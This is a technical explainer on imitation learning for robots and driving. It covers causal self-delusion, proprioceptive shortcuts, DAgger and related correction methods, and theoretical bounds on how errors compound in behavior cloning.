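Statisticians describe the correction as the difference between observing an action and intervening to set it, and write an intervention as do(a). With θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the outcome, the two calculations are

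$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

An imitator that uses the version on the right treats its choices as interventions, so it can still learn from the results of its actions, but not from having chosen them. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. Machine 1 was the good one. Of the three imitators that counted their choices as evidence, one played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, another mostly played machine 2, and the third found machine 1. All three imitators that treated their choices as interventions ended up mostly playing machine 1.

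More recordings don't help, because the network only learns the left-hand formula more precisely. The delusion is harmless when the observations reveal the hidden fact. If the good machine had a green label, the imitator's own choices would add no information under either formula. A policy is most at risk when the demonstrator acted on something missing from the recordings, such as a siren the camera didn't pick up.

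### Robots that rely on their own joints

Many robot policies receive camera images along with readings of the robot's own joint angles or gripper position, known as *proprioception*. These readings can mislead a policy in much the same way as the slot machines. A person who steers a robot arm toward a can knows where the can is, so in the recordings the arm's position is evidence of the can's position. When the policy steers, the arm's position reflects only the policy's earlier estimates.

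Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this in simulation. The policies trained on object positions with random noise added, and learned to rely partly on the arm instead. The weight they gave to the reading of the object's position was

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise and $V$ is the variance of the error when the policy infers the object's position from the arm. In one task with 12 mm of noise, α was 0.25 for diffusion policies. On recorded states, then, a reading that was off by 10 mm shifted a policy's implied estimate by only 2.5 mm. This protection weakened or vanished when the policies took control. If the reading stayed off in the same direction, the arm drifted that way, and its new position then seemed to confirm the wrong reading. All 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks followed the false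 reading by more than α, and eight followed it all the way.

Real robots over-rely on these readings too. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts at that height, but in none out of 30 when the table was 8 cm lower or 10 cm higher. Correcting the height reading by hand restored its success rate to 30 out of 30 at both new heights, so the reading clearly caused the failures.

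In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined when adding proprioception makes a policy fail. They had a camera-only policy carry out a simulated assembly task, and for ten steps replaced its actions with those of a policy that also had proprioception. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it often made the attempt fail when the arm had to find a part and change direction. The developer of a humanoid robot reports in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* that the robot jittered in place despite an excellent validation loss, because it had learned how to continue a motion but not how to start one.

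### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to hide the misleading input, but this can also remove useful information. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a running robot scored −38 when it was given only its current joint positions and 820 when it was also given the previous ones. The demonstrator scored 1,336. The robot reached 1,250 when they trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless it helped predict the next one. This method worked much less well on camera images.

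Hiding proprioception has similar trade-offs. Without it, Zhao and colleagues' robot succeeded in all 30 trials at one new table height and 29 of 30 at the other, but it needed extra wide-angle cameras and a different way of specifying its movements. The humanoid's developer hid the joint positions during part of training, initially 60% of the time, which forced the policy to use its cameras. In Lu and colleagues' tests, precise joint information mattered for threading. The policy succeeded 44% of the time with cameras alone, 33% with both inputs, and 53% when they slowed learning from proprioception only around changes of motion.

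For tasks that need memory, Mark and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to pick out a few important moments, such as the opening of a drawer, and gave the policy those instead of the full history. Average success on the real robot rose from 13% to 54%. However, someone has to define the important moments for each task, and detecting them takes several seconds. On one task, a policy given the full history did as well once there were enough demonstrations.

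Experiments can also show which inputs matter. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. This took only tens of rollouts on the two control tasks. But it requires a way to score rollouts, an environment where failed attempts are acceptable, and inputs that, unlike raw images, separate into meaningful parts.

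The other option is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the policy reaches. On a simulated walking robot, Wen and colleagues' method scored 1,296 using only recordings. Asking the demonstrator 100 times gave a score of 701, and asking 1,000 times gave 2,170, close to the demonstrator's own 2,428.

Asking the demonstrator questions can also cure self-delusion, if the demonstrator knows the hidden fact. The imitator chooses first, and the demonstrator then names the correct choice. Over many games, the network learns that its own earlier guesses don't predict the answer. Ortega and colleagues explain why recordings can't generally replace the demonstrator. If the imitator plays machine 3 where the recorded person played machine 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with machine 3 doesn't help, because the person in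 that one probably chose it because of the hidden fact.

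## Asking people to correct the policy where it goes: DAgger and its relatives

In DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the demonstrator says what to do in the states that the policy reaches. Behavior cloning has labels only for states drawn from $d_{\pi^*}$, and DAgger adds labels for states drawn from $d_\pi$. Because $d_\pi$ changes with every round of training, one extra round of labels isn't enough, so the algorithm alternates between labeling and training.

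### The algorithm, line by line

For a car with a human demonstrator on board, DAgger runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, drive the car with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the demonstrator has control with probability $\beta_i$, and the current policy has it otherwise.
3. For every state $s$ along the way, record the action that the demonstrator would take there, $\pi^*(s)$. These pairs form the new dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$.
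4. Add $\mathcal{D}_i$ to $\mathcal{D}$, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on all of $\mathcal{D}$ by ordinary supervised learning.
6. After $N$ rounds, return whichever policy does best on validation data.

Setting $\beta_1 = 1$ makes the first round plain behavior cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta_i$ is zero from then on, so the policy does all the driving and the person turns a steering wheel connected only to the recorder. If the car drifts toward the shoulder, it keeps drifting, and the dataset gains a run of frames from near the shoulder, each paired with the steering a person would have used to get back.

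A positive $\beta_i$ helps in the early rounds, when the policy is so poor that it would otherwise spend most of its time in states that later policies never visit. Keeping the old data matters because a policy trained only on the newest round could lose the ability to handle situations from earlier rounds, as Bagnell notes.

### What "no regret" means and why it helps

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory about predictions made in rounds. In each round, a learner commits to a policy before seeing the examples it will be scored on. The examples may change from one round to the next, even adversarially. The learner's *average regret* is its average loss over all the rounds minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best on the same examples. A learning algorithm is *no-regret* if this difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. A no-regret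 learner will still have a large loss if every available policy does badly on the examples.

Ross and colleagues noticed that imitation fits this scheme if the examples in round $i$ are the states that the policy of round $i$ brings about. The loss for that round is

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s, \pi)\big],$$

where $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from the demonstrator in state $s$. Training on everything collected so far is an established online strategy, "Follow the Leader". When the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one clear minimum), its average regret falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$. The reason is stability. After fifty rounds, one more round barely moves the best fit, so the next policy drives much like the last one and mostly meets states that the dataset already covers.

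Take the version in which the policy does all the driving, and write $\gamma_N$ for the average regret and $\epsilon_N$ for the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Then

$$\min_{i} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\big] \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N .$$

The first inequality holds because the smallest of N numbers can't exceed their average, and the second is the definition of regret. Suppose the policies from 20 rounds depart from the demonstrator in an average of 5% of the states they reach, and the best single policy would have done so in 2% of the same states. Then at least one of the 20 policies has an error of 5% or less. If further rounds cut the regret from 3 percentage points to 0.3 while the error of the best single policy stays at 2%, at least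 one policy has an error of 2.3% or less.

That error is measured on the policy's own states, so it is the $\epsilon_\pi$ of the recoverability bound. As long as the training loss is at least as large as the probability of a wrong action, the two results combine into

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the task. For a fixed u and $\epsilon_N$, this bound grows linearly with T, while the plain clone's grows quadratically.

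If the demonstrator sometimes takes control during data collection, the collected states differ somewhat from those the policy would reach alone. The chance that the demonstrator acts at least once in T steps is at most $T\beta_i$, so $\beta_i$ has to fall well below 1/T before the difference becomes negligible. On a 1,500-step drive, a $\beta$ that halves every round drops below 1/T in round 12.

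### What the guarantee depends on

Someone has to label new states in every round, and the labels have to be what that person would really do there. A single policy in the class also has to fit all the collected states, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. A small network may fit frames from the middle of the road but fail when it has to fit frames from the shoulder as well. In Bagnell's statement of the theorem, either the supervised problem becomes too hard to solve with error ε over the rounds, or some policy along the way, not necessarily the last, matches the demonstrator with only about Tε mistakes.

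A small u is the third condition. On a cliff, where u is about T, the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger's proof assumes a no-regret learner, and neural networks aren't guaranteed to be one. Bagnell argues that many learning algorithms are stable enough in practice for DAgger to work anyway. But the number of rounds in the theory is pessimistic. It is on the order of uT even with unlimited rollouts per round, which means thousands of rounds for a one-minute drive, whereas the original paper's experiments used 20.

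### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person supplied the steering labels. The policy was a linear function of the colors in a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen, and it updated the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled frames.

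The plain clone did not improve over 20 laps of ordinary demonstrations. The laps were so similar that later ones added little about how to recover. Bagnell puts the clone's failures at three or four per lap. With the same number of labels, DAgger's kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. Both methods searched the same class of linear policies, so the clone's failures can't have come from a model too simple for the task. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which keeps u small and makes this a favorable case for the theory.

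The second test was a simplified Super Mario Bros., in which the policy chose which of four buttons to press. The demonstrator was not a person but a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed up against one. The plain clone often got stuck in that position until time ran out, and more recordings didn't help. A copycat effect may have contributed, since the inputs included Mario's last six actions. Policies trained with DAgger also reached those positions, but the planner labeled them with the moves it would make, and the policies learned to get unstuck. Even the best version covered only 3,030 units of stages that averaged about 4,250.

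The policy did slightly better when the planner took some of the steps in early rounds than when the policy took them all (3,030 against 2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest that the policy, acting alone, got Mario stuck in one place and filled the dataset with near-identical frames. The 20 rounds used 100,000 labels. A program can supply these automatically, but a person labeling at the speed of the game would have needed about five and a half hours.

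The third test was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, from a standard collection of about 6,600 words. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, even though the classifier trained with the correct previous letter and had to use its own prediction when reading. Training it on its own predictions with DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5%. The gain is small because a wrong prediction affects only a small part of the next input and leaves the image of the next letter unchanged, whereas a wrong turn in a kart changes the whole image.

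DAgger has also worked outside games. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned from a human pilot's corrections to fly between tree trunks in dense forest nearly as well as the pilot. Many of its remaining crashes happened when it dodged one tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next. Corrections can't prevent these crashes if the policy has no memory of what has left its view.

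### Forward training and SMILe

DAgger grew out of two earlier methods by Ross and Bagnell. One of them, *forward training*, learns a separate policy for every step of the task. The policy for step 1 trains on starting states. For step 2, the step-1 policy acts once, the demonstrator takes over, and a second policy trains on what the demonstrator does next. The process repeats for each later step. Each policy therefore trains on exactly the distribution of states it will meet in use, so later policies can learn to recover from the mistakes of earlier ones. The proof is much simpler than DAgger's, but a one-minute drive would need 1,500 policies, trained in order, with nothing usable until the last one is ready.

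*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the demonstrator in full control and gradually shifts control to learned policies. Each round trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture reaches, then moves a little probability from the demonstrator to that policy. At the end, the demonstrator is removed, and each action comes from a learned policy chosen at random. The method's weakness is that the early policies stay in the mixture. With the settings that Ross and colleagues used, the first policy, a plain clone, still picks about 11% of the actions after 20 rounds. At that point, SMILe's kart still fell about twice a lap.

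### Letting a person take over

When DAgger is used for driving, a person provides labels by turning a wheel that isn't connected to the car. Drivers steer by feeling how the car responds, and *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that losing this feedback makes their labels worse. If the person and the policy share control step by step, the person experiences the policy's interruptions as a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they fight an aircraft's oscillations. Running a half-trained policy in a real car is also dangerous.

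In HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), the policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and hands over again. Only the person's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset. With $g(s) = 1$ while the person is in charge and 0 otherwise, the car follows

$$\pi_i(s) = g(s)\,\pi_H(s) + \big(1-g(s)\big)\,\hat\pi_i(o),$$

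where $\pi_H$ is the human, who can see the whole state $s$, and the policy has only the observation $o$.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavior cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. All three methods started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 human actions, and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds, as the person's share of control shrank, which fits the complaint about label quality. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the behavior-cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. HG-DAgger's steering angles were also closer to a human's. Kelly and colleagues consider the road test too small for firm conclusions.

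DAgger's proof doesn't fully apply to the takeover method, HG-DAgger. The proof requires labels for all the states that the policy visits, but HG-DAgger has none for the moments before the person reacts, which is when the policy made its mistake. It therefore teaches the policy to recover from mistakes more directly than to avoid them. It also relies on a person to spot danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues say that it doesn't suit tasks where people can't.

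### Making recovery data without asking anyone

For some tasks, researchers can calculate corrections from geometry instead of asking a person for them. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each of ALVINN's camera images to make 14 new views, with shifts of up to 1.25 meters and rotations of up to 6 degrees. For each view, he calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

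Twenty-five years later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA did much the same with a modern network in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They mounted three cameras behind a windshield. The left and right cameras recorded what the center camera would have recorded if the car had drifted sideways, and software generated images for other offsets and angles. The team labeled each shifted image with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project, the team's first trial network only classified images by which of three cameras they came from, to check that the offset was visible at all.

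Bojarski and colleagues trained the system on about 72 hours of driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as they assumed in their simulator, that is one takeover every five minutes. The software that shifts the camera view treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, so it distorts poles and other cars, especially in larger shifts. A more basic limit is that someone has to know the correct action for the altered view. Simple geometry gives that action in lane keeping, but no comparable formula gives the next move for a half-folded shirt that has slipped off the table.

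Another approach is to disturb the demonstrator. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, added random noise to a person's commands while the person was controlling a robot. The robot strayed a little, the person corrected it, and the recording kept the correction. The noise should resemble the mistakes the policy will make, so DART first trains a clone $\hat\pi$ on a few demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the demonstrator's:

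$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}\right].$$

This matrix, scaled up to allow for the clone making larger errors when it acts on its own than on recordings, becomes the covariance of the noise. The noise therefore pushes mostly sideways if the clone's errors are mostly sideways.

Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Policies trained on 40 ordinary demonstrations succeeded 49% of the time. When 30 of the 40 demonstrations contained noise with three times the variance of the clone's measured error, the success rate rose to 79%. Doubling that variance lowered the success rate to 72%, perhaps because people found the robot harder to control.

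With a program as the demonstrator, DART matched DAgger on four simulated walking and running robots, and performance dropped much less during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise lowered the demonstrator's score by 5%, while DAgger had to run policies that scored over 80% below the demonstrator. Noise that wasn't based on the clone's actual errors worked poorly. DART collects data in states near good behavior, where small errors begin, so the data doesn't show a policy how to recover once it gets well outside those states.

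### Robots trained on corrections in 2025 and 2026

Collecting corrections has since become a standard stage in training robots, usually after behavior cloning has produced a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most teams use the takeover version. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), for example, an operator takes over a clothes-folding robot whenever its state looks unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal. *RePO-VLA* (2026) calls this "DAgger-style" rather than DAgger because the person supplies a corrected ending after something goes wrong and doesn't label every state the policy visited.

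Most reported gains come from comparing a robot before and after correction, so they combine the effect of the corrections with the effect of having more data. *DreamVLA* (2026) separates the two for a simulated humanoid. It compares a version that went through three rounds of DAgger, ending with 800 training trajectories, with one trained on 800 successful trajectories from the demonstrator alone.

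| Training data | Trajectories | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| One round of DAgger | 400 | 17% | 55% | 58% | 1% |
| Two rounds | 600 | 30% | 54% | 62% | 7% |
| Three rounds | 800 | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| Demonstrations | 800 | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |

On the two tasks where the clone never succeeded, it still never succeeded when trained on four times as many demonstrations. The Tux Kart experiment had found the same thing fifteen years earlier with a far smaller network. On the other two tasks, corrections beat extra demonstrations by 6 and 12 percentage points. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so the smaller gap could be due to chance.

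Real robots can improve a lot from little data. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), five to 20 corrected episodes per task raised average success across eight tasks from 48% to 77%. Ten corrections raised a toolbox-packing robot's success from 13% to 80%. *Recova* (2026) reports that mean success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks including stacking rings and handling mahjong tiles. As the robot learned to draw a tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. People can also correct a robot without fully taking over. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), they gave only occasional steering hints to robots that were inserting bread, hanging cups or pushing balls, and training on the steered runs still raised success in every round.

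*Pixel-UMI* (2026) shows how rounds of correction build on each other. Its robot first learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket from sensor recordings of people doing both tasks. Before any corrections, it got through 7% of the work on average. This rose to 51% after one round of corrections and 80% after two. Each round let the robot get further into the task, where it ran into failures that earlier corrections could not have covered.

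In the same *Pixel-UMI* experiment, training on whole corrected runs gave 80%, against 70% for the human segments alone. The whole runs did better even though they include the stretch that led to the failure, which *RePO-VLA* warns against treating as if a demonstrator had performed it. A likely explanation is that the policy does the task well enough for most of a corrected run, up to the point of failure, so those stretches are useful examples too.

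Handing control to the operator smoothly is a separate engineering problem, especially for robot hands with many joints. If the operator's fingers are in a different position from the robot's when they take over, the robot's hand jerks, and the dataset records the jerk as part of the correction. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewind the robot to just before the failure, show the operator both poses so they can be aligned, and blend the two commands over two seconds. Their robot then succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials on each of five tasks, although some of the training used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) after the corrections. Twenty successes in 20 trials are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

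How often people can rescue a failing robot indicates how large u is in practice. *FailPoint-X* (2026) put people in control of simulated robots in states where a policy had failed, and they completed the task in 88.8% of attempts. Most of these failures were therefore recoverable, at least for short tabletop tasks in a simulator. Covering 240 failures took people 2,799 attempts.

The human effort that corrections require is one reason to combine them with reinforcement learning. *π*0.6* (2025) did so with robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. The combination roughly halved the number of failures and more than doubled the robots' output per hour on some of the harder tasks. People still had to intervene, judge the results and reset the scene after each attempt.

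### Recordings that can't answer

All these methods need something that recorded footage lacks. DAgger needs a demonstrator who can respond to new states, DART needs to disturb the demonstrator during recording, and shifted images need a rule for the correct action in the altered view. A video of a stranger folding a shirt provides none of these. It shows only what that person did, and nobody can ask them what they would have done if the sleeve had caught on the table edge.

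Developers who start from video bring people back in later. In *EgoSteer*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a two-handed robot on 9,606 hours of first-person video of human hands. They added 187 hours of people operating the robot remotely, followed by a round of corrections in which an operator pressed a foot pedal to take control. These corrections had to come from people watching this robot fail. The final system succeeded 75% of the time across 45 tasks. Part of the later data was meant to bridge the difference between human and robot hands, so the amount of it doesn't reflect covariate shift alone.

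To avoid asking a person for each correction, one could search a video library for a moment that resembles the robot's failure and copy what the person in the video did next. *Learning from Failure* (2026) tested a version of this on robots' failed attempts. Training on failed states labeled with the unchanged retrieved action gave a success rate of 58.7%, compared with 62.7% for training on the same attempts without corrections. The gap could be due to chance, but the retrieved actions didn't help, because they had suited a different scene. Adapting an action to the robot's scene requires a model that predicts where each possible correction would lead, and the label then comes from that prediction instead of from a person.

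## When errors do not grow with the length of the task

The quadratic bound T²ε allows for a policy whose mistakes all happen at the edge of a cliff. Behavior cloning would rarely produce such a policy, because it picks the one that best fits a set of complete recordings. On 1,000 recordings of a demonstrator who never falls, a 10% chance of stepping off at the start adds about 105 to the total log loss, while a policy that never steps off adds nothing. Training would therefore choose the safe policy if the policy class contains it.

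*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) turned this observation into a general theorem. Under certain assumptions, how far a clone falls short of its demonstrator doesn't depend on the number of steps.

### The bound

The theorem covers behavior cloning with log loss, when the demonstrator has one fixed action for each state. It also assumes *realizability*, which means that the class of policies being searched contains the demonstrator's own policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

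$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the *regret*, the expected extra cost of a rollout when the clone $\hat\pi$ acts instead of the demonstrator $\pi^*$. On the right, R is the highest possible total cost of a rollout, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of demonstrations, each a complete recorded run. The logarithm is natural. The small probability δ allows for the chance that the demonstrations are unrepresentative. The horizon T does not appear in the bound.

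If a run either succeeds or fails, R = 1. With a million policies, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is 8 × 19.1/1,000, or about 0.15. The clone therefore fails at most about 15 percentage points more often than the demonstrator, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can cost 1, as for a car that may be off the road, then R = T. The clone then loses at most about 15 steps out of 100, or 1,530 out of 10,000, so the bound on the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length.

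The example assumes that the clone uses the same policy at every step, which researchers call *parameter sharing*. If the clone could choose any of the million policies at each step, a 100-step task would have $10^{600}$ combinations, and the same guarantee would require about 73,000 demonstrations. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose demonstrator could follow a different rule at every step. Nearly all practical systems share parameters, since they use a single network with fixed weights for the whole task.

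However, a million policies is a tiny class. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and by the formula it would need more than half a billion demonstrations. Foster and colleagues extend the result to infinite classes by replacing log |Π| with subtler measures of complexity (for simple linear policies, roughly the number of input features). Even so, the theorem is much more informative about how the need for data changes with the length of a task than about how many recordings a robot needs.

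### Why the length drops out

The argument is simplest when every candidate policy, like the demonstrator, has one fixed action per state. Let q be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during a run. The chance that it matches all n recordings is then $(1-q)^n$. For q = 2% and 1,000 recordings, that is less than two in a billion. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any with a q of 2% or more matches every recording is below 0.2%. Training picks a policy that matches them all (at least one exists, by realizability), so its q is almost certainly below 2%. The number of steps in a run does not affect this result, because each recording is a single test that a candidate passes or fails as a whole.

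So far, q describes runs in which the demonstrator acts. What matters in use is how often the clone departs from the demonstrator when the clone is acting. Foster and colleagues write ρ(π ‖ π′) for the probability that, during a run controlled by π, the policy π′ would have chosen a different action at least once. The key step of their proof is that

$$\rho(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \rho(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

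As in the proof of the quadratic bound, cars driven by the two policies stay together until the first disagreement, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever policy is driving. Per-step error can depend on which policy is driving, which is how an ε of 0.001 on the demonstrator's states could become 0.37 on the cloned policy's own states. Counting the runs that contain at least one disagreement avoids this problem because each run counts at most once.

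A run without any disagreement does as well as the demonstrator's would, and a run with at least one does at most R worse. The regret is therefore at most Rq.

For policies that assign probabilities, Foster and colleagues replace q with a distance between two distributions over whole runs. Adding up the log loss along a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would take all of the demonstrator's actions in it. Minimizing that sum is maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method, applied to complete runs. A standard result then gives

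$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) = \sum_{\text{runs}} \Big(\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}} - \sqrt{P^{\pi^*}}\Big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $P^\pi$ is the probability of each possible run under policy π. This *squared Hellinger distance* is 0 if the two policies produce the same runs equally often and 2 if they have no runs in common. It is at least a quarter of ρ, which accounts for the rest of the 8 in the theorem.

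The result also changes the case for querying the demonstrator during training. DAgger's bound grows linearly with T when mistakes are recoverable, and cloning now has a linear bound too. Foster and colleagues built a task with two states, two candidate policies and easily recoverable mistakes, and proved that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of T/n, even if it can query the demonstrator. Interaction can still help for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In their two-step example, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule and the second is easy to learn. A clone has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn to correct the mistake.

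### Demonstrators who vary

If the demonstrator's actions vary, two copies of the same driver would soon disagree with each other, so counting disagreements no longer works. For such demonstrators, the bound becomes, up to constants and a factor of log n in the second term,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the outcome. It is the variance in expected total cost due to the choice of action at each step, summed along the run. A driver who passes a tree on the left or the right with equal safety adds nothing to σ².

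Since σ² is never more than R², the bound is still independent of length when R = 1. But it shrinks more slowly as data accumulates. Cutting the first term to a tenth takes 100 times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times for a demonstrator with fixed actions. If the policy can lose 1 at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² in the worst case, and Foster and colleagues proved that questioning the demonstrator doesn't avoid this. The growth is linear in T again if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount.

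### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks that they could lengthen from 50 to 500 steps. These included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In both, the demonstrator was a neural network that always took the action it rated highest. The clone was a network of the same design with fresh weights, so its policy class was sure to contain the demonstrator. The researchers scaled the rewards to keep the total the same as the task got longer.

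For a given number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall in Walker2d hardly changed as the task got longer. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data.

In the text-generation test, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The clone did get worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings require a more complicated policy, and the demonstrator's weights did grow with length. Both effects were mild in a simple lane-changing game. The explanation fits the theorem, but the size of a network's weights is only a rough proxy for the complexity of its policy, so the bracket test supports the theorem less directly than the other two.

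Cloning was already known to do well on Walker2d. Spencer and colleagues had cloned demonstrators on seven standard control tasks, using 25 recordings for each. On Walker2d, the clone scored 5,349 and the demonstrator 5,496. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the clone scored slightly higher than the demonstrator (4,605 against 4,487). The largest gap was on a four-legged robot, where scores varied widely from run to run. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results by optimizing better and trying different networks. They concluded that the common benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding that engineers see in real systems.

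### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues explain the difference between benchmarks and real systems by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited demonstrations to separate the effects of compounding errors from those of a shortage of data.

| Regime | Does the class contain the demonstrator's policy? | Does the demonstrator visit every state the clone can reach? | Loss from plain cloning |
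|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least 1/C as often as the clone | At most TCuε |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε |

Spencer and colleagues show that in the Goldilocks regime, a learner with a simulator can bring the loss down to the order of Tε without asking the demonstrator anything. The learner runs its policy in the simulator to see which states it reaches, then gives more weight to the recordings of those states. In the hard regime, only the demonstrator can supply the missing information. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many practical problems are in the Goldilocks regime, but they don't measure how many.

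Unlike the easy regime, the other two involve *misspecification*, which means that realizability fails. This can happen because the network is too small or because its inputs lack information the demonstrator had. For example, if a driver slows down for a siren that wasn't recorded, no network of any size can reproduce the driver's policy from the camera images alone. De Haan and colleagues attributed braking and copycat failures to causal confusion, but Spencer and colleagues attribute them to misspecification together with limited data, at least when the policy's inputs include everything relevant.

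### What misspecification does to log loss

Log loss can amplify a small misspecification in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose, as an invented example, that one drive in 10,000 is in snow, each drive has 10,000 steps, and the class contains only two policies. Policy A copies the demonstrator perfectly except in snow, where it gives each of the demonstrator's actions a probability of 1%. Policy B gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 99.98% at every step of every drive.

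Policy A goes wrong on one drive in 10,000, while policy B makes at least one mistake on 86% of drives. But in the snow, policy A's loss is about 4.6 at each of 10,000 steps, which averages to 4.6 per drive over all drives, compared with 2.0 for policy B. With enough recordings, we would therefore select policy B if we chose by log loss.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this can happen even when no policy in the class gives any action an extremely low probability. If the best policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator, the policy that log loss selects can have a squared distance on the order of ε²T, up to the point where it has little in common with the demonstrator. With ε² = 0.0001 and T = 10,000 steps, training may return a useless policy even though the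 class contains an excellent one.

Changing the loss function helps only to a limited extent. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can amplify error in proportion to T, including some interactive methods such as forward training. In their example for this broader claim, though, the best policy is almost perfect, so the amplified error is still very small.

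A method that compares candidate policies on whole runs can avoid error amplification using recordings alone. It looks for the policy that holds up best against every rival in the class, which takes an impractical amount of computation when the class is large. Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to matching this method for one simple family of text generators.

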